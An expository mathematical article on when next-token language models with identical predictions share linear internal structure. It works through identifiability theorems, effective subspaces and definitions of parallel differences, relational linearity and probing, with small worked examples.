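# Identifiability of linear properties in next-token language models

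## How can two language models predict alike and differ inside?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. To do this, it turns the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found simple geometric patterns among these vectors in trained models. For example, the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" tends to be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Researchers call such properties linear because they involve lines, planes and the maps that preserve them.

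In statistics, identifiability is the extent to which a model's observable behaviour determines its internal quantities. Suppose two language models give the same probability to every next word after every text, and one of them has the parallel steps. Must the other have them too? Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) asked this question in *All or None* and proved that, under stated conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models that give the same next-word probabilities or in none of them.

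The answer matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Much of that work looks for directions in a network's vectors that represent concepts. If another network could make the same predictions without such a direction, the finding applies only to the network studied. Otherwise, it holds for every network that makes those predictions.

### From text to probabilities

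Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The context x is the sequence of tokens so far. The network turns the whole context into one vector f(x) with d coordinates, called the embedding of the context. The output layer stores a vector g(y), also with d coordinates, for each token y, called the token's unembedding. The entire network is needed to compute the embedding of each new context, while the unembeddings are a look-up table that stays fixed after training.

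To score a token, the model takes the dot product of the two vectors: it multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results, f(x)·g(y) = f1g1 + … + fdgd. The softmax formula then turns scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y')) over all tokens y' in the vocabulary.

The exponential turns each score into a positive number, and dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A token whose score is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Below, a next-token predictor is any model of this form.

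Decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models and most of their successors, fit the formula with at most a small change in notation. The last layer produces a vector h(x) at the final token of the context x. To score each possible next token y, the output layer takes the dot product of h(x) with a row of weights w(y) and, in some models, adds a bias b(y), which raises or lowers that token's score in every context. The formula has no separate bias term, but the dot product can include the bias if we define f(x) = (1, h(x)) and g(y) = (b(y), w(y)). Their dot product is b(y) + w(y)·h(x), which is the network's score. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) used this device in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* and showed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 belong to the model family, along with BERT and several image models. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language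 Models* (2026) still uses the same softmax model as its starting point.

The formula puts no restriction on how a network computes f(x). Marconato and colleagues let f be any function from texts to vectors, so only the dimension d limits what a model can express. The formula therefore describes only the last layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn against applying results about the last layer to the intermediate layers, where much interpretability work takes place.

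### Only differences between unembeddings matter

Compare the probabilities of two tokens y and y' after the same context. Both have the same Z(x) underneath, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second. Taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(y|x) / p(y'|x)] = f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g(y') = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y')).

This quantity is the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. It is zero when they are equally probable and positive when y is more probable. The unembeddings appear on the right-hand side only as a difference, so adding the same vector to every unembedding would not change any probability.

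For this reason it is convenient to pick an arbitrary reference token y0 and measure every unembedding relative to it, writing g0(y) = g(y) − g(y0). The products f(x)·g0(y) for all tokens y determine all the log-ratios after the context x, and since the probabilities must add up to one, the log-ratios determine every probability. The vectors therefore affect the model's predictions only through these products.

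### Equivalent models and identifiability

Two models are distribution-equivalent if they give every token the same probability after every context. A test based only on next-token probabilities cannot tell them apart, however many texts it uses.

In the classical definition, a statistical model is identifiable when different parameter values always produce different distributions, so that unlimited data would single out one value. A model that predicts y as (a + b)·x is not identifiable, because data can determine the sum a + b but not a and b separately. Neural networks are not identifiable either. Roeder and colleagues give the example of exchanging two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, which changes the parameters but not the function the network computes.

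Such an exchange doesn't matter for studying representations, because it leaves f and g unchanged. To determine how much f and g can vary while the predictions stay the same, a weaker definition of identifiability is more useful. We first choose a class of transformations that count as mere changes of description. The model is identifiable up to that class if any two versions with the same distribution differ only by one of those transformations. A claim of identifiability must therefore specify the class. A wider class makes the claim easier to prove but less informative.

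"Identifiability" has two senses. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), identifiability theory usually compares what a model has learned with the true hidden variables that generated the data. Roeder and colleagues, like Marconato and colleagues, instead compare two learned models with each other. Marconato and colleagues do this without any assumption about hidden variables behind language.

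### An example with four words

A vocabulary of four tokens and vectors with two coordinates are enough to show what can change. Place the unembeddings at the corners of a square:

g(easy) = (0, 0), g(easiest) = (0, 1), g(lucky) = (1, 0), g(luckiest) = (1, 1).

The first coordinate distinguishes the two adjectives, and the second distinguishes the plain form from the superlative. In a context's embedding f = (f1, f2), a larger f1 raises the probability of "lucky" relative to "easy", and a larger f2 raises the probability of superlatives relative to plain forms.

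We can build a second model by multiplying each unembedding by the matrix S = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which sends (a, b) to (a + b, b), and replacing each embedding (f1, f2) with (f1, f2 − f1). A tilde marks the new vectors.

| Token | g | Score f·g | g̃ = Sg | Score f̃·g̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| easiest | (0, 1) | f2 | (1, 1) | f1 + (f2 − f1) = f2 |
| lucky | (1, 0) | f1 | (1, 0) | f1 |
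| luckiest | (1, 1) | f1 + f2 | (2, 1) | 2f1 + (f2 − f1) = f1 + f2 |

The two models are distribution-equivalent because they produce the same scores, and therefore the same probabilities, for every context. For example, if the first model embeds a context at (1, 2), the four scores are 0, 2, 1 and 3, and the probabilities are about 3%, 24%, 9% and 64%. The second model embeds that context at (1, 1) and produces the same scores and probabilities.

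The two models share only part of their geometry. In the first model, the superlative steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are both (0, 1). In the second, both are (1, 1). The two steps are equal within each model, so the four words form a parallelogram in both, but it is a square only in the first. The step from "easy" to "lucky" is (1, 0) in both models, so the angle between it and the superlative step falls from 90 degrees in the first model to 45 in the second, while the length of the superlative step grows from 1 to about 1.41.

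The embeddings also differ. Two contexts have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, which are at right angles, and (1, −1) and (0, 1) in the second, which are 135 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, is 0 in the first model and about −0.71 in the second, even though both models make the same predictions.

The parallelogram also appears in the second model because both models have the same probabilities, and therefore the same log-ratios. The steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are equal, so in any given context the log-ratio of the probability of "easiest" to that of "easy" equals the log-ratio for "luckiest" and "lucky". In this example, both equal f2. The right angle doesn't correspond to any such property of the probabilities, so it need not be preserved.

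In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give a general way to change a model's vectors without changing its predictions. Every g(y) becomes Ag(y) + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector, and every f(x) is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. The two matrices cancel in the dot product, and β adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't affect the softmax. Training doesn't favor either version, because its objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that angles and inner products between concept directions have no obvious meaning as they stand. They then choose an inner product by adding the principle that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular.

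Invertible matrices and constant shifts keep straight lines straight, equal displacements equal and the dimension of a subspace unchanged, but they can change angles and lengths. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a quantity changes while the network's function stays the same, it is a property of the parameters and not of the function.

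### The same freedom in real networks

Engineers use a version of this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with four-bit numbers, rotates the vectors that pass between the blocks of a transformer and adjusts the neighbouring weights so that the output does not change. The model's normalisation steps rescale each vector to a standard size. A rotation does not change a vector's size, so it is compatible with RMSNorm, the simpler kind of normalisation, once the learned scale factors have moved into the adjacent weights. LayerNorm, the older kind, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction in the space. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a solution, which first rewrites the network in an equivalent RMSNorm form. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated copy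 gives the same output as the original on every input, and points out that such a change can generally go undetected.

Rotations are milder than the change in the four-word example, because they preserve angles and lengths and alter only the coordinates. A standard transformer might need an extra linear layer after its final normalisation to apply a shear like S, but the softmax model class allows the shear because it places no limits on f. The example does not show that invertible matrices and shifts are the only changes that leave predictions unchanged. Proving that requires a theorem that holds only under certain conditions.

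### Why the regularities are puzzling

Reports of linear structure long predate today's models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) tested word vectors from a small recurrent network on 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "good" is to "best" as "rough" is to what. They subtracted the vector for "good" from the vector for "best", added the vector for "rough", and picked the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the same direction as the result. With the largest vectors, this method answered almost 40% of the questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for random guessing. On the adjective questions alone, it answered about 24% correctly. These vectors came from the input side of the network, so they are not unembeddings in the sense used here, but they show the same pattern of equal steps.

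Later work found similar patterns at the output end of much larger models. Park and colleagues found directions for concepts such as male/female and English/French in LLaMA-2. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. extended the approach to more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet, in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" refers to the family of claims that networks represent concepts as directions or subspaces. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

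The evidence for linear structure is mixed. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies but under 30% on a larger one, and that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle. Still, linear structure appears in many models that differ in size, training data and maker, which needs explaining because predictions alone do not determine the vectors.

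Marconato and colleagues distinguish the question of why other models should share a linear property that one model has (its ubiquity) from the question of why any model has it in the first place (its origins). A complete answer to the first can leave the second unanswered. Suppose that after some context the log-ratio of "easiest" to "easy" is 2, while that of "luckiest" to "lucky" is 1. The parallelogram requires the step from "easy" to "easiest" to equal the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", which would make these two numbers equal. No next-token predictor with this distribution can therefore have the parallelogram, so all the equivalent models share its absence. Where the parallelogram does appear, explaining its presence requires an emergence account, which starts from the regularities of the text, the training procedure or the architecture.

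## What do models with identical predictions have in common?

In the four-word example, a change of coordinates left every prediction unchanged. Adding one vector to all the unembeddings would also have preserved the predictions. If a model's vectors are varied enough, no other changes preserve them. Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for the whole family of softmax models, drawing on nonlinear independent component analysis, which studies how to recover hidden signals from mixtures. Marconato and colleagues weakened the assumptions, then proved a more general theorem that doesn't require varied vectors and also covers models of different dimensions.

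### The linear identifiability theorem

A model with d-dimensional vectors satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings f(x) and its unembedding differences g0(y) each span the whole space. Vectors span a space if every point in it is a weighted sum of them. For example, a model with three-dimensional vectors fails the condition if all its embeddings lie in one plane through the origin.

Take two distribution-equivalent next-token predictors of the same dimension d, and suppose that the first satisfies the diversity condition. Then there is an invertible matrix A such that, for every context x and every token y,

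f(x) = A f̃(x) and g0(y) = A⁻ᵀ g̃0(y),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Two models with this relation are linearly equivalent.

The conclusion is strong because the same matrix A relates the two models' embeddings for every text, even though the networks may have different architectures and compute their embeddings by very different nonlinear functions. Any d contexts with linearly independent embeddings (none of them a weighted sum of the others) are enough to determine A. Once A is known, one model's embedding of any other context determines the other's.

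### How the proof works

Because the two models give equal probabilities, their log-ratios relative to the reference token y0 are equal too:

f(x)·g0(y) = f̃(x)·g̃0(y) for every context x and token y.

Each of these equations relates two numbers. To relate the embeddings themselves, we combine the equations for several tokens. The differences g0(y) span the space, so we can choose d tokens whose differences are linearly independent. Let U be the d × d matrix that has these differences as its columns, and let Ũ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. The d equations then become Uᵀf(x) = Ũᵀf̃(x). Because the columns of U are linearly independent, U has an inverse, and therefore

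f(x) = A f̃(x), with A = (Uᵀ)⁻¹Ũᵀ.

The context x does not appear in the formula for A, which is why the same matrix works for every context.

We next show that A is invertible. The first model's embeddings span the space, so we can choose d contexts with linearly independent embeddings and make these the columns of a matrix V. The second model's embeddings of those contexts form a matrix Ṽ, and V = AṼ. Each column of V is therefore A times a column of Ṽ. Since the columns of V span all d dimensions, A must be invertible.

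To relate the unembeddings, we substitute f̃(x) = A⁻¹f(x) into the equation between log-ratios. This gives f(x)·g0(y) = f(x)·A⁻ᵀg̃0(y), so the vector g0(y) − A⁻ᵀg̃0(y) is perpendicular to every embedding f(x). The embeddings span the whole space, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Hence g0(y) = A⁻ᵀg̃0(y), which completes the proof.

The proof uses one half of the diversity condition, the span of the unembedding differences, to construct a linear map between the two models' embeddings. It uses the other half, the span of the embeddings, to show that this map is invertible and then to determine how the unembeddings are related. It assumes diversity only for the first model. The second model is then diverse too, because an invertible matrix maps a spanning set to another spanning set.

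In the four-word example, with "easy" as the reference token, the differences for "lucky" and "easiest" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, so U is the identity matrix. In the second model they are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The formula gives A = [[1, 0], [1, 1]], which maps the second model's embedding (f1, f2 − f1) to the first model's embedding (f1, f2).

The vector Uᵀf(x) lists the log-ratios of the d chosen tokens after the context x, so anyone who knows the probabilities can compute it without seeing the network. Each model's embedding is an invertible linear transformation of this vector, so the two embeddings are linear transformations of each other. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) applies the same algebra to a single model. It compresses the probabilities of the entire vocabulary into as many log-ratios as the final hidden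 state has coordinates, which are enough to recover that state up to multiplication by a matrix.

### What changed from the original theorem

Roeder and colleagues state the second half of their result for the unembeddings themselves: g(y) equals some invertible matrix times g̃(y). This is slightly too strong. If we add (1, 1) to all four unembeddings in the example, the probabilities stay the same but "easy" moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and no matrix can do this because any matrix times the zero vector is zero. Marconato and colleagues avoid this problem by using the differences g0, which such a shift doesn't change.

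That version also has weaker assumptions. It requires only that one of the two models be diverse and that its embeddings span the space. Marconato and colleagues' restatement of the earlier theorem required both models to be diverse and the differences between embeddings to span the space. The change matters for networks whose output layer has a bias. Their embeddings have the form (1, h(x)), so the difference between any two has first coordinate 0, and the differences can't span the space even when the embeddings do.

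### When is a model diverse?

The reference token contributes only the zero vector to the differences g0(y), so a diverse model needs at least d + 1 tokens. Language models usually have many more. The smallest GPT-2 has a 768-dimensional representation and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An image classifier with ten classes and a 64-dimensional representation has at most nine independent differences, so it can't be diverse. Roeder and colleagues describe the requirement as easy to meet for language models with large vocabularies but restrictive for classifiers with few classes.

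Even when there are enough tokens, their vectors may not point in enough directions. Roeder and colleagues consider it a mild assumption for neural networks that they do, because randomly chosen vectors have zero probability of all falling into a smaller subspace. That argument is less convincing for the embeddings, because the architecture can confine them to such a subspace. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, so if it is the last step before the output layer and has no learned offset, all the embeddings lie in a subspace of dimension d − 1. The model then fails the diversity condition however large its vocabulary is.

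If some of the chosen differences are almost weighted sums of the others, U is still invertible, but its inverse contains very large numbers. This does no harm when the two models' probabilities are exactly equal, but when they differ slightly, it can magnify the discrepancy. Roeder and colleagues suggest choosing other tokens, which amounts to a stronger diversity condition. They leave a detailed analysis to later work.

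### What can differ when diversity fails

Marconato and colleagues give a small example in which the unembedding differences do not span the space. Three tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so all the differences lie along the second axis. The first coordinate of an embedding adds the same amount to every token's score and cancels in the softmax, so it can be any function of the context. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to it, which bends a straight row of embeddings into a curve. The predictions stay the same, but no matrix relates the old embeddings to the new ones.

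The unembeddings can likewise vary without changing the predictions when the embeddings do not span the space. For example, we can give the four-word model a third coordinate that is 0 in every embedding, so that f(x) = (f1, f2, 0), and 0, 5, 0 and −5 in the unembeddings of "easy", "easiest", "lucky" and "luckiest".

| Token | Unembedding g | Score f·g | g without its third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
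| easy | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| easiest | (0, 1, 5) | f2 | (0, 1) |
| lucky | (1, 0, 0) | f1 | (1, 0) |
| luckiest | (1, 1, −5) | f1 + f2 | (1, 1) |

The scores are the same as in the original model, because the new coordinate is always multiplied by 0. But the step from "easy" to "easiest" is now (0, 1, 5), and the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" is (0, 1, −5). Their dot product is 1 − 25 = −24 and each has length √26, so their cosine similarity is −24/26, or about −0.92. The two steps were equal in the original model, but now they point in nearly opposite directions, 157 degrees apart.

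Any number t could replace the 5. With third coordinates t and −t, the cosine of the angle between the two full steps is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), which is 1 when t = 0, 0 when t = 1, and approaches −1 as t grows. A model's predictions therefore place almost no limit on this angle.

No linear map turns the original model's unembeddings into this model's. In the original, the vector for "luckiest" is the sum of the vectors for "lucky" and "easiest", and every linear map preserves such a sum. In the new model, "lucky" and "easiest" add up to (1, 1, 5), but "luckiest" is at (1, 1, −5). The linear theorem does not apply because the embeddings span only a plane. The last column of the table still contains the original vectors, so the part of the geometry that affects the predictions is unchanged.

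### The parts of the vectors that affect predictions

Marconato and colleagues isolate this part for any next-token predictor. Let F be the space that the embeddings span and G the space that the unembedding differences span. Write P_F for the orthogonal projection onto F, which replaces each vector with the nearest point of F, and P_G for the projection onto G. The effective subspaces are

M = Im(P_F P_G) and N = ker(P_F P_G)^⊥.

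The image of a matrix, Im, is the set of vectors it can produce. Its kernel, ker, is the set of vectors it sends to zero, and ⊥ denotes the set of all vectors perpendicular to a given set. M is the perpendicular projection of G onto F, and N is the perpendicular projection of F onto G. The result for N follows because the vectors perpendicular to a matrix's kernel are the ones its transpose can produce, and the transpose of P_F P_G is P_G P_F.

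To see why only these shadows matter, split an embedding into its component in M and a remainder. The remainder lies in F and is perpendicular to the shadow of G, so it is perpendicular to G itself. It adds nothing to the dot product with any unembedding difference. The same argument applies to the unembeddings, with the roles of F and G exchanged, and so

f(x)·g0(y) = P_M f(x) · P_N g0(y),

where P_M and P_N are the projections onto M and N.

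In the three-dimensional example, suppose some contexts have embeddings that point in different directions in the plane. Then F is the plane whose third coordinate is 0, and G is the whole space, because the differences (0, 1, 5), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, −5) are linearly independent. Both shadows are the plane F. Projecting the two superlative steps onto N removes their third coordinates and leaves (0, 1, 0) for each. The steps are therefore parallel within N, though far from parallel in the full space.

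M and N are both the overlap of F and G when the projections onto F and G can be applied in either order with the same result. For example, if F contains the first two axes of a three-dimensional space and G the first and third, M and N are both the first axis. (The paper's version of this example has a misprint in the formula for P_G, which uses the second axis in place of the first.) In general, M and N can differ from the overlap and from each other. Suppose that, in a plane, every embedding has the form (a, 0) and every unembedding difference has the form (b, b). The lines F and G meet only at the origin, but the log-ratios are ab, which need not be zero. Here M is all of F and N is all of G.

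M and N always have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity:

dim M = dim N = dim F − dim(F ∩ G^⊥).

The effective complexity is the number of dimensions that the embeddings span, minus the number of those dimensions that are perpendicular to every unembedding difference. It cannot exceed d, and it equals d exactly when the model is diverse. This formula follows the paper's appendix, because the version in the main text has a misprint.

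### The general theorem

Now let the two models have dimensions d and d̃, which may differ, and mark the second model's subspaces with a tilde. The models are extended-linearly equivalent if their effective complexities are equal and there are matrices A and B such that, for every context and token,

P_M f(x) = A P_M̃ f̃(x) and P_N g0(y) = B P_Ñ g̃0(y).

The matrix A must map M̃ invertibly onto M, and B must map Ñ invertibly onto N. The two matrices must also satisfy AᵀB = P_M̃ P_Ñ, so that they cancel in the dot product. For two diverse models of the same dimension, all the projections are the identity and this condition becomes B = A⁻ᵀ, which is ordinary linear equivalence.

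Marconato and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that two next-token predictors are distribution-equivalent if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. The theorem requires neither a diversity condition nor equal dimensions.

The proof that equal probabilities imply extended linear equivalence starts, as before, from the equality of the log-ratios and combines enough tokens to span G and G̃. The matrices of differences may no longer have inverses, so Marconato and colleagues use pseudo-inverses. A pseudo-inverse undoes a matrix except on the directions that the matrix sends to zero. The proof then combines enough contexts and compares the ranks of the resulting matrices to show that M and M̃ have the same dimension. For the converse, the condition on AᵀB makes every product f(x)·g0(y) equal to f̃(x)·g̃0(y), so all the log-ratios agree, and therefore all the probabilities do too.

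The original four-word model and its three-dimensional version illustrate the theorem. Here A and B can both be the 3 × 2 matrix that turns (f1, f2) into (f1, f2, 0). This matrix also turns each original unembedding into the N-component of the new one. The 5 and the −5 lie outside N, so the theorem does not restrict them.

The general theorem covers every model with a given distribution, but it guarantees less about each one than the linear theorem does. Outside the effective subspaces, the vectors can differ in ways that no matrix describes, such as the cosine wave. Whether a linear property, such as a linear probe or a linearly encoded relation, carries over to all equivalent models therefore depends on where in the space it holds.

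### Why effective complexity belongs to the distribution

Distribution-equivalent models always have the same effective complexity, so effective complexity is a property of the distribution they share. We can also see this without the theorem, because effective complexity can be computed from the probabilities alone. It equals the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) of a table with one row for each context and one column for each token, where each entry is the log of the ratio between the token's probability and y0's in that context.

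The table's rank, meaning its number of independent rows or columns, equals the dimension of M. Each row depends only on the embedding's component in M, so the rank cannot be higher than that. It cannot be lower either, because no nonzero vector in M is perpendicular to all the unembedding differences. In the four-word example, the columns are 0, f2, f1 and f1 + f2. Only two of these are independent, so the rank is 2 in both the two-dimensional and the three-dimensional model. A different reference token would change the entries but not the rank.

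A table of rank k always factors into k-dimensional vectors, one for each row and one for each column, and any two such factorizations differ only by an invertible k × k matrix. This is, in effect, the linear theorem again. So every next-token predictor has a diverse counterpart with k coordinates and the same predictions, and no model with those predictions can have fewer coordinates. A model that fails the diversity condition has more coordinates than its distribution requires.

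*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that a similar number can be estimated for real networks from their outputs. For Pythia 1.4B, an openly available language model, the estimate was almost exactly 2,048, the number of coordinates in its hidden state. For a model with 768 coordinates, the estimate was only 757. The method counts dimensions in the raw scores, whose rank differs from that of the log-ratios by at most one. The estimate is based on where the singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes to the table, drop sharply. The 11 missing directions may therefore still contribute a very small amount, in which case the model would still be diverse as the theorem defines it.

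Another measure, the logit rank, applies the same idea to longer stretches of text. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines it using tables that pair possible beginnings of a text with possible continuations. A distribution has logit rank d if none of these tables has a rank above d. This condition is stricter than a limit on effective complexity, which concerns only the next token. If a distribution meets it, a hidden state with d coordinates can hold all the information needed to generate the rest of the text, and a matrix that depends on the latest token can update that state at each step. The paper reports that modern language models have low logit rank.

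Both identifiability theorems compare models with the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions, extended linear equivalence also holds for models with different vocabularies, restricted to the tokens they share. The theorems also require exactly equal probabilities, while separately trained networks agree only approximately.

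## What counts as a linear property?

A linear property is a statement about the vectors inside one model, whereas linear equivalence is a relation between two models. For example, the difference between two words' vectors may be parallel to the difference between another two, or a linear classifier may be able to identify a text's language from its embedding. To find out whether equivalent models share such a property, we need to define it using only the embeddings f and the unembeddings g, because the theorems relate those. Marconato and colleagues define parallel differences, relational linearity, linear subspaces, linear probing and linear steering in this way.

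### Parallel differences

Two vectors u and v are parallel in a subspace Γ if P_Γ u = β P_Γ v for some nonzero number β, where P_Γ is the orthogonal projection onto Γ. β can be negative, so vectors that point in opposite directions count as parallel.

Parallel steps can have different lengths. In the four-word example, the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest" are both (0, 1). If we move "luckiest" from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the second step becomes (0, 2). The steps are still parallel, with β = 1/2, but the four words no longer form a parallelogram.

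Parallelism in the effective subspace N corresponds exactly to a pattern in the probabilities. Take four tokens y1, y2, y3 and y4, and let u = g(y2) − g(y1) and v = g(y4) − g(y3). Lemma 8 of Marconato and colleagues states that u and v are parallel in N if and only if there is a number β ≠ 0 such that, for every context s,

log [p(y2|s) / p(y1|s)] = β log [p(y4|s) / p(y3|s)].

This holds because the two log-ratios are f(s)·u and f(s)·v, and only a token difference's component in N affects its dot product with an embedding. So f(s)·u = f(s)·P_N u, and likewise for v. If P_N u = β P_N v, then f(s)·u = β f(s)·v for every context s.

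For the converse, suppose that f(s)·u = β f(s)·v for every context s, and let w = u − βv. Then w is perpendicular to every embedding, and so to the space F that the embeddings span. Because w also lies in G, the span of the unembedding differences, P_F P_G w = P_F w = 0, so w is in the kernel of P_F P_G. N consists of the vectors perpendicular to that kernel, so P_N w = 0 and P_N u = β P_N v.

The lemma requires the same β for all contexts. The log-ratios of 2 and 1 ruled out a parallelogram earlier, but the steps can still be parallel in N if the first log-ratio is twice the second after every context.

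### Relational linearity

Parallelism concerns the unembeddings of single tokens. To describe how a model represents a whole text, Marconato and colleagues use an idea they trace to Paccanaro and Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts Using Linear Relational Embedding* (2001). That approach represents each entity as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the vector for "Jimi Hendrix" by the matrix for "plays" should give the vector for "the guitar".

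The version for language models splits a text into a context s, a query q and a one-token reply y. The context might be "All roads lead to Rome", the query "What is the written language?" and the reply "English". The query can also be a sentence fragment, as when s is "Rome", q is "is the capital of" and y is "Italy". The model embeds the context alone as f(s) and the context followed by the query, written sq, as f(sq).

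A model linearly represents the query q on a subspace Γ of G if there are a d × d matrix R_q and a vector r_q such that, for every context s,

P_Γ f(sq) = P_Γ (R_q f(s) + r_q).

Relational linearity means that the part of f(sq) that lies in Γ can be computed from f(s) by multiplying by a matrix and adding an offset. The matrix and the offset may depend on the query q but not on the context s.

The subspace Γ determines which replies the property covers. For a yes/no question, Γ can be the line spanned by u = g(yes) − g(no). The log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question is f(sq)·u. Relational linearity on this line means this log-ratio equals w·f(s) + b, with w = R_qᵀu and b = r_q·u. On a larger Γ, the property covers more replies and is harder to satisfy.

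Consider a model with two coordinates in which g(Rome) − g(Roma) = (1, 0) and g(yes) − g(no) = (0, 1). Let q be "Is the text written in English?" and suppose that, for every context with embedding f(s) = (f1, f2),

f(sq) = (f1², 2f1 − 1).

If Γ is the second axis, the model linearly represents q on Γ, with R_q = [[0, 0], [2, 0]] and r_q = (0, −1). The log-ratio of "yes" to "no" is 2f1 − 1. For a context with f1 = 2, the log-ratio is 3, so "yes" is about 20 times as probable as "no".

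The first coordinate of f(sq) is not a linear function of f(s), but it doesn't affect this log-ratio. On the whole plane, relational linearity can fail. For example, three contexts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) are equally spaced, so a matrix with an offset would map them to equally spaced points. But the first coordinates of their f(sq) are 0, 1 and 4, which are not equally spaced.

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states in standard transformers. Some function can therefore almost always compute f(sq) from f(s). The real restriction is that this function must be linear apart from an offset.

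The restriction rules anything out only when there are enough contexts. For a yes/no question, w and b contain d + 1 adjustable numbers, so they can fit any log-ratios on d + 1 contexts whose embeddings are in general position, which is 4,097 contexts for a model with 4,096 coordinates. The definition avoids this problem by requiring one matrix and one offset to work for every context.

### Linear subspaces

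Relational linearity can connect a model's reply to a question with the words it would have predicted had nobody asked. The relevant directions in the space of f(s) form the subspace

Γ_q = Im(R_qᵀ P_Γ).

In the two-coordinate example, Γ_q is the first axis, because the reply to the question about English depends only on f1. The difference between "Rome" and "Roma" lies along this axis, and their log-ratio as the next word after the context is f1. The log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the question is 2f1 − 1, so it increases as the context favors "Rome" over "Roma" more strongly.

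The general definition is as follows. A model linearly represents a subspace Γ' of G relative to the query q if, for every pair of tokens whose difference g(y') − g(y) lies in Γ', there is a vector γ in G such that, for every context s,

(g(y') − g(y))·f(s) = γ·(f(sq) − r_q).

The left-hand side is the log-ratio of the probability of y' to that of y directly after the context. The right-hand side is the same number, computed from the embedding of the context with the query attached.

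A model that linearly represents q on Γ also linearly represents Γ_q relative to q, provided that Γ_q lies in G (Proposition 11). This holds because any token difference δ in Γ_q has the form R_qᵀγ for some γ in Γ, so δ·f(s) = γ·R_q f(s) = γ·(f(sq) − r_q), where the last equality follows from relational linearity. In the example, γ is (0, 1/2).

The proposition has little content when Γ_q contains few token differences. Because a vocabulary is finite, a line in a space of thousands of dimensions may contain no token differences at all. The definition then holds trivially because there are no token pairs for it to constrain.

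### Relational probing

A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property from a representation. The relational version tries to predict the model's reply to a question from the embedding of the context alone. Let Y be a set of possible replies, such as "past", "present" and "future" for a question about a sentence's tense. Write p(y|sq; Y) for the probability of y after the question, rescaled so that the replies in Y add up to one. The model can be linearly probed for q on Y if there are weights w_y and biases b_y such that, for every context s and every reply y in Y,

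p(y|sq; Y) = exp(w_y·f(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y'·f(s) + b_y'),

where the sum runs over all replies y' in Y.

By Proposition 13, such a probe exists if the model linearly represents q on a subspace Γ that contains all the differences between the unembeddings of the replies. We can take w_y = R_qᵀg(y) and b_y = r_q·g(y). For any two replies y and y', relational linearity then gives

(g(y) − g(y'))·f(sq) = (w_y·f(s) + b_y) − (w_y'·f(s) + b_y').

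The left-hand side is the model's log-ratio and the right-hand side is the probe's. All the log-ratios agree, so the rescaled probabilities do too.

Marconato and colleagues do not state the converse, but it follows from a pseudo-inverse argument that they use for another result. Suppose that a probe matches the replies exactly, and choose one reply y* in Y as a reference. Let D be the matrix with columns g(y) − g(y*) for the other replies, W the matrix with columns w_y − w_y*, and c the vector of bias differences b_y − b_y*. Equality of the log-ratios means that, for every context,

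Dᵀf(sq) = Wᵀf(s) + c.

Now multiply both sides by the pseudo-inverse (Dᵀ)⁺. The product (Dᵀ)⁺Dᵀ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of D's columns, which is the span Γ of the reply differences. Therefore

P_Γ f(sq) = (Dᵀ)⁺Wᵀf(s) + (Dᵀ)⁺c,

which is relational linearity with R_q = (Dᵀ)⁺Wᵀ and r_q = (Dᵀ)⁺c. An exact probe for a set of replies and relational linearity on the span of their differences are thus the same property.

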